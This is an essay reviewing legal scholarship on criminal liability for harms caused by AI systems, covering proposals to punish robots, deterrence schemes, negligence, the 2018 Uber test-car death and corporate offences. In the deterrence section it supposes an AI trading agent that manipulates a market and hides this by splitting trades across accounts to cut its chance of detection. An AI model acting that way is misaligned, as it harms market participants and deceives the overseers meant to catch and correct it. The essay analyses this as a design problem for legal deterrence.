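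Lima's main objection has little force against Mulligan, whose argument doesn't require the robot to deserve punishment. Mulligan argues that a robot is either as blameworthy as a human or like a rock, and that its moral status gives us no reason to spare it in either case. This leaves out creatures that can suffer but aren't to blame. If a dog bites a postman, for example, it would be cruel to hit it with a bat to make the postman feel better. Mulligan avoids this problem only because she assumes that robots feel neither pain nor shame.

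Mulligan's preferred remedy is noxal surrender, an early medieval practice in which the owner of an animal or object that had caused serious harm handed it over to the victim or the victim's family. A robot's victim could then keep the robot, or drag it into a field and hit it with a baseball bat. Mulligan admits that her argument is "outlandish". She also worries that innocent owners would lose an expensive machine, so for them she suggests milder measures, such as letting the owner pay the robot's value instead, or having someone examine its code and erase some of its memory.

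Mulligan cites mixed psychological evidence on whether any of this would satisfy victims. One experiment found that revenge satisfies people when the wrongdoer recognises that their own earlier actions led to the suffering. Lima's definition of punishment includes a similar understanding. Mulligan concedes that a robot may not be able to show this understanding in a way people appreciate, and hopes that formal recognition by a court or the public could take its place. Other research she cites found that revenge can keep people thinking about the offence longer.

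Eng and Yam tested this more directly in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm but Not of Experiencing Punishment*. In a pilot study, people considered machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them accordingly. In further experiments, people got less of a sense of justice from punishing a machine than from punishing a human. The second half of the paper's title suggests why. These results count against Mulligan's proposal, because its whole purpose was satisfaction. They don't rule out noxal surrender, in which victims get control of the machine itself, but she would need evidence that this works better.

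In a 2020 online survey, people similarly thought AI systems and robots deserved punishment for harm, but attributed no mental states to them and doubted that punishing them would serve its usual purposes. The urge to punish may also depend on the setting. People who watched a robot admit to wrongdoing in an online video were sometimes willing to punish it, but those who met one in a laboratory were not. This variation makes the urge to punish a poor basis for a criminal code.

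### Deterrence without blame

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, reach almost the same practical conclusion as Lima by a different route. They start from cases in which an AI causes harm and there is no human criminal, or none that anyone can identify. They think one could make a coherent case for punishing the AI itself, because doing so could express condemnation and deter others. They complain that when Asaro argued that robots cannot be deterred, he ignored the distinction between special deterrence, which works on the offender, and general deterrence, which works on others. A penalty that does not deter the robot might still make its developers more careful.

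Abbott and Sarch also answer Lima's point about blame. Criminal law already has strict liability and already imputes employees' states of mind to companies, so they see no reason in principle why it could not do something similar for AI. They still oppose punishing AI, because it could have serious drawbacks and would need radical legal changes when less disruptive solutions exist. They would have to reconsider if those drawbacks disappeared and the alternatives failed, whereas Lima would object until the machines themselves were different.

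In *Hard AI Crime*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) propose deterring AI without blaming it. Their example is an advanced AI trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. The designer isn't guilty, and the agent lacks the properties it would need for criminal responsibility, so nobody can legitimately be punished. In *Crimes without criminals* (2025), they describe such harms as ones that no human planned or could even foresee. They propose a system of deterrence for AI that is separate from criminal law and draws on the economic theory of crime.

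In its simplest form, that theory treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the expected penalty. If *g* is the gain, *p* the probability of getting caught and *s* the size of the sanction, the crime pays when

*g* > *p* × *s*.

Suppose manipulating a share price would earn the trading agent $1 million, and the chance of detection is one in ten. A $5 million sanction would have an expected cost of only $500,000, so the manipulation would still be profitable, but a $20 million sanction would have an expected cost of $2 million and make it unprofitable. Human criminals often don't calculate like this, because they are drunk, angry or sure they won't be caught. A machine can, if its designers build the sanction into its decisions as a cost. Nerantzi and Sartor call it a *machina economica*, after the perfectly calculating *homo economicus* of economics textbooks.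 Such a machine doesn't have to fear the sanction or understand why the conduct was wrong.

A current project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law develops the same idea. It places AI agents between persons and things, as actors that may commit crimes intentionally but, like young children, are not culpable. Unlike a child, an AI agent can be built with a mechanism for obeying the law in its decision-making. Only humans could be punished, either for leaving out this mechanism or for carelessly handing their decisions over to the agent.

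Under this formula, the agent can lower its expected cost either by obeying the law or by hiding what it does. If splitting its trades among many accounts cuts the chance of detection to one in a hundred, the expected cost of the $20 million sanction falls to $200,000 and the manipulation becomes profitable again. A designer would therefore have to keep the agent from influencing *p*, or penalize concealment heavily as well, which would still require someone to detect it. People also conceal their crimes, but some refrain from crime because they think it is wrong, a reason that a pure *machina economica* would not have.

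## Who should answer for the harm instead?

If a machine can't be guilty, prosecutors have to look at the people around it. In Giannini's summary, Lima considers several ways of holding them liable. These overlap a good deal with Hallevy's first two models, though Lima does not compare them in that summary.

The simplest case is deliberate use. A man who orders a drone to drop a brick on his neighbour is guilty of assault, just as if he had thrown the brick himself. He would also be guilty under Hallevy's perpetration-via-another model, though Hallevy would add a sufficiently advanced machine as a second defendant. Lima considers the drone a tool, however advanced it is.

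Sachoulidou (2024), a criminal lawyer who wrote a report on Greek law with Lima, argues in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* that intent can be hard to prove even when someone deliberately misuses an AI system, because intent requires some knowledge of what will happen and the user may not know what the system will do. For example, someone might tell an AI agent to make trouble for his former employer, and the agent might shut down a network that the employer shares with a hospital. He may never have thought about the patients, and a vague awareness that something bad could happen may not be enough to show that he intended to harm them.

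Lima turns to negligence and recklessness for well-meaning designers and operators. She limits negligence to results that they should have foreseen and that could occur "within the usual performance of the AI agent". Recklessness is harder to apply across legal systems, because German law has no separate category for it. If an engineer ships a robot lawnmower after seeing in tests that it sometimes doesn't stop for a child's foot, a German court would have to decide whether the engineer accepted that a child might get hurt, which is a form of intent, or trusted that it wouldn't happen, which is negligence.

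Lima's use of negligence is close to Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model. Her phrase about usual performance may be narrower, but it is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning after release, because its usual performance keeps changing.

Lima is more doubtful about *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes a bakery pay for the damage when its delivery driver hits a parked car, even if it chose and trained the driver carefully. The rule is attractive here because an AI agent, like an employee, is intelligent and acts with some independence. But it comes from tort law, which mainly decides who pays. Few people would want to convict the baker of homicide because the driver ran someone over, and Lima argues that criminal law requires more before it convicts the person in control.

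Lima thinks strict liability would work best in combination with a negligence requirement, as in product liability. American courts hold a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a lawnmower that left the factory with a missing bolt, however careful the manufacturer was. If the complaint is about the lawnmower's design, they usually ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is similar to a negligence test. A criminal version might require proof that the product was unsafe and that its maker fell short of a testing standard, but not proof of what anyone was thinking.

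### A higher threshold for killing

Lima argues that the threshold for convicting a human should vary with the sophistication of the AI agent, the human's degree of control and the type of crime. It should be higher for serious crimes such as killing, and could be lower for destroying an inexpensive item belonging to someone else.

This protects defendants where they have the most to lose, and it fits how criminal law grades homicide, since murder requires a worse state of mind than manslaughter. It fits less well with how the law treats property damage. In Germany, carelessly killing someone is a crime, but carelessly breaking their vase is only a civil matter. The legislature made carelessness enough for homicide because so much is at stake. If Lima means that a prosecutor should have to prove more fault for a death than for a broken vase, her proposal would reverse this order, and deaths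 would be the harms most likely to leave nobody liable.

The proposal makes more sense if the threshold rises with the seriousness of the conviction rather than of the harm. A careless programmer could then be guilty of a lesser homicide offence but not of murder. Even then, Lima would disagree with Hallevy about the programmer whose bank-robbing machine unexpectedly kills someone, because a murder conviction would require proof that the programmer intended the death.

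### When a bridge collapses

Lima accepts that an AI agent may malfunction even when people do everything right. She compares this to a bridge collapse and concludes that "not everything can or should be regulated under criminal law". According to Giannini, Lima thinks society should learn to live with such cases, in line with the argument of Gless and colleagues that AI systems are an exceptional risk.

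People don't usually accept a bridge collapse so calmly. After the Morandi bridge in Genoa fell in August 2018 and killed 43 people, prosecutors put dozens of people on trial. Lima is talking about cases where everyone took due care, so the trial doesn't refute her argument, but somebody has to establish that they did. With a bridge, investigators can compare the design and maintenance records with engineering standards developed over generations. AI developers have far fewer standards to follow. Sachoulidou expects the European Union's AI Act to produce more, but worries that companies will help write them with their own costs in mind. A company that followed a weak standard would save money and also have a defence against a charge of negligence.

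Lima thinks administrative sanctions may often serve better than criminal law. A regulator can fine a company, suspend its licence or order a product off the market, usually without proving that anybody had a guilty mind. The AI Act relies primarily on administrative and monetary penalties and does not create a framework of criminal liability, as the Spanish judge Peralta Gutiérrez (2026) points out in *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law*.

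But a fine normally requires that someone broke a rule. If everyone around the machine did everything right, the regulator has nobody to fine either, though it can still order changes to the machine. Administrative sanctions are more useful for faults that are too small, or spread among too many people, for a criminal trial. Civil law or insurance can deal separately with compensation for the victim.

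### Why negligence can miss everyone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. In one example, a pet robot learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and runs into a child. Nobody told it to gallop, and perhaps nobody could have guessed that it would. Abbott and Sarch, and Nerantzi and Sartor, start from similar cases when they discuss punishing or deterring the machine itself. Lima accepts that nobody would be criminally liable in some of these cases, so it matters how many such cases there would be.

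Negligence depends on what a person should have foreseen, but it is unclear in how much detail. Someone who drives with faulty brakes can easily picture the crash. The owner of a self-driving car knows that software sometimes fails, but not that a reflection from a rooftop will confuse it on a particular street. If general awareness of failure is enough, almost anyone who uses a machine is negligent when it goes wrong, but if the owner had to foresee the reflection, almost nobody would be negligent.

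Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) call this the "negligence dilemma" in their *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for the Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation that drafts treaties on human rights and criminal law. They reject the excuse that the machine acted on its own. A zoo manager who lets a tiger out can't defend himself by saying tigers are uncontrollable, because that is why he had to keep it in. They also reject strict criminal liability for everyone involved in making and using AI, since society benefits from the technology. They suggest states might limit criminal liability to people who ignore state-of-the-art standards or fail to take reasonable measures against the risks.

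The tiger example defeats the excuse, but it is an easy case because nobody has a good reason to let a tiger out. Companies have a good reason to release AI systems, which are useful, so a court has to decide how much testing is enough. Ugo Pagallo, another legal scholar whose work Giannini reviews, would have courts consider how likely a robot's controllers and recovery functions are to behave in particular ways. A court could then ask how often this kind of car misreads reflections, which an expert might be able to answer, instead of whether the owner could have imagined it.

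Even when someone was clearly careless, it can be hard to say who. A self-driving car might crash because of a mislabelled training image, a programmer's oversight, a faulty sensor and a board that rushed the car to market. Each mistake might have been harmless without the others. Lawyers call this the problem of many hands, and it has long existed in large companies. Learning systems make it worse because engineers may be unable to trace the crash through the software to any of these mistakes.

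Legislators could instead put one person in charge of watching the machine and make that person liable. Sachoulidou allows for this if the law sets out the duty, but warns that the supervisor may lack meaningful control. People who watch a reliable machine for hours stop paying attention, and when it fails they may have only a second or two to react. Users may also learn as little as possible about their machines so they can later say they foresaw nothing. Mandatory training would make that harder to claim.

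Sachoulidou therefore accepts that there should be some responsibility gap. Where nobody could have predicted the harm, she thinks acknowledging the gap is better than convicting someone on an oversimplified account of what caused it. The doctrine of permissible risk supports this view. Countries allow driving because of its benefits, even though some careful drivers will predictably kill people. Victims of a permitted risk have to tolerate some harm, and Sachoulidou notes that this may leave them without redress.

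Permissible risk is hard to define when a technology is new and changing quickly. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez give the example of a useful chatbot that provides false and possibly defamatory information once in 10,000 uses. If people ask it 100 million questions a day, it gives 10,000 false answers a day, even though the error rate sounds tolerable. A human who said false things about people that often would get little credit for being accurate the other 99.99 per cent of the time.

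### Punishing the risk instead of the harm

Another response is to make the dangerous conduct itself a crime, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Such crimes are called endangerment offences, and drunk driving is one. Sachoulidou considers making it an endangerment offence to release an AI system with unlimited learning possibilities and without sufficient safeguards. A prosecutor would not have to prove which mistake caused the harm, or that anyone foresaw that particular harm. But such an offence might discourage developers from building systems that learn, even though learning often makes them safer, and it could make far too much conduct criminal.

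Such an offence can be broad. In 2018, a committee reviewing Singapore's Penal Code proposed one for people in charge of a computer program that is likely to injure someone or to cause "danger or annoyance to the public". They would be guilty if they knowingly failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this, and could go to prison for a year. Read literally, this covers a shop owner whose chatbot keeps sending customers irritating messages. In 2021, a law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law objected that the proposed offences did not define precisely enough what people would have to do.

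Lima could accept a narrower offence, because it would punish humans for their own carelessness. It wouldn't close the responsibility gap, though, since any offence that requires fault leaves some harms for which nobody is guilty. An offence without a fault requirement would close the gap by convicting people who had done nothing wrong, which Lima, Sachoulidou and the Council of Europe's experts all want to avoid.

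The Council of Europe asked its crime committee to draft a legal instrument on AI and criminal liability by the end of 2025. In December 2025, the working group concluded that the subject was too broad for a general instrument, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2026). The group narrowed its work to deepfakes, and in February 2026 a majority confirmed that it would draft a recommendation rather than a binding text.

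The group's survey of member states helps to explain the choice. Peralta Gutiérrez reports that half of the states that replied knew of court cases or investigations involving crimes that AI had committed or facilitated. Nearly 80 per cent of the reported offences concerned sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. Most of them therefore involved a human using AI as a tool, which is the kind of case Lima finds easiest. The survey doesn't show that responsibility gaps are rare, since a harm that no one thinks is a crime may never reach the police.

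### The Uber test car

In March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone. Bo (2022) opens *Are Programmers in or 'out of' Control?*, a study of programmers' criminal responsibility, with this crash.

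Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Nobody used the car as a weapon, so the obvious candidate under Lima's scheme is negligence by the user, since a reasonable safety driver would have been watching the road. The plea to endangerment changed the required mental state from negligence to recklessness, because endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The state no longer had to prove that the driver caused Herzberg's death, only that she knowingly took the risk. A conviction for creating the danger rather than causing the death is also roughly what one would expect under Lima's higher threshold for killing.

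Uber's own conduct also fits negligence. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of drivers. The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. An approach borrowed from product liability would suit these facts, because a court could judge whether the design was reasonable without having to find one engineer to blame.

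*Respondeat superior* could have made Uber liable through the driver, its employee, without any theory about the car. Lima's doubts about the rule apply here too, because it would make Uber guilty of the driver's lapse rather than of its own decisions. Those decisions seem the better reason to blame the company, since it could foresee that people who spend whole shifts watching a car drive itself would get distracted, even if it could not know which driver would look at a phone or when.

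Several people had been careless, so the crash was neither a responsibility gap nor like Lima's bridge, but prosecutors charged only the person in the driving seat.

Newer traffic laws shift more responsibility from drivers to manufacturers. Since 2021, French law has protected drivers from liability for traffic offences that occur while a car's automated system is properly in control. The manufacturer can be liable for deaths and injuries that happen then, but only if a prosecutor proves fault. The think tank interface describes a similar shift under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act and proposes the same for AI agents that give their users little control. Neither law would have helped Uber's driver much, because her car still needed someone to watch the road.

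### Charging the company

When employees commit a crime for their company, an American prosecutor can try to attribute their intent to the company. When AI agents do the harm, there may be no employee whose intent can be attributed, as with the small trading firm Mondaq describes, whose traders were asleep. Mihailis Diamantis, an American scholar of corporate crime, proposes treating a company's AI as an employee for this purpose if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company would then answer for the AI's actions as it does for those of its staff.

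This is *respondeat superior* with a machine in the employee's place. It avoids Lima's objection to machine defendants, since only the company would stand trial. But it still requires a guilty mind, and Diamantis would let courts infer one from a pattern of harmful conduct. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* calls the idea "an elegant repair" but objects that such a pattern may be difficult to prove, since a single serious incident might not be enough. It also objects that precautions would make no difference to guilt, so a company that had tested its agents for months would be as guilty as one that hadn't tested them at all.

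Tech Policy Press therefore proposes a corporate offence for harm by AI. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 provides a model. Under the Act, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI could make a company guilty when its agents cause serious harm, unless it had taken reasonable precautions.

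Such an offence would be close to Lima's combination of strict liability and negligence. The prosecution wouldn't need to prove what the agents or any employee intended, and the case would depend on the company's own choices about testing and supervision. Uber, for example, might have had to explain why it put one person in each car. Lima should find a corporate defendant acceptable, since she thinks companies share in human experience through the people who run them. The offence would be harder to reconcile with her higher threshold for killing, because a company could be convicted of a death without proof of intent or recklessness, which is a lower threshold than many human defendants face. A lighter penalty, or a name for the offence that doesn't suggest homicide, might answer that objection.
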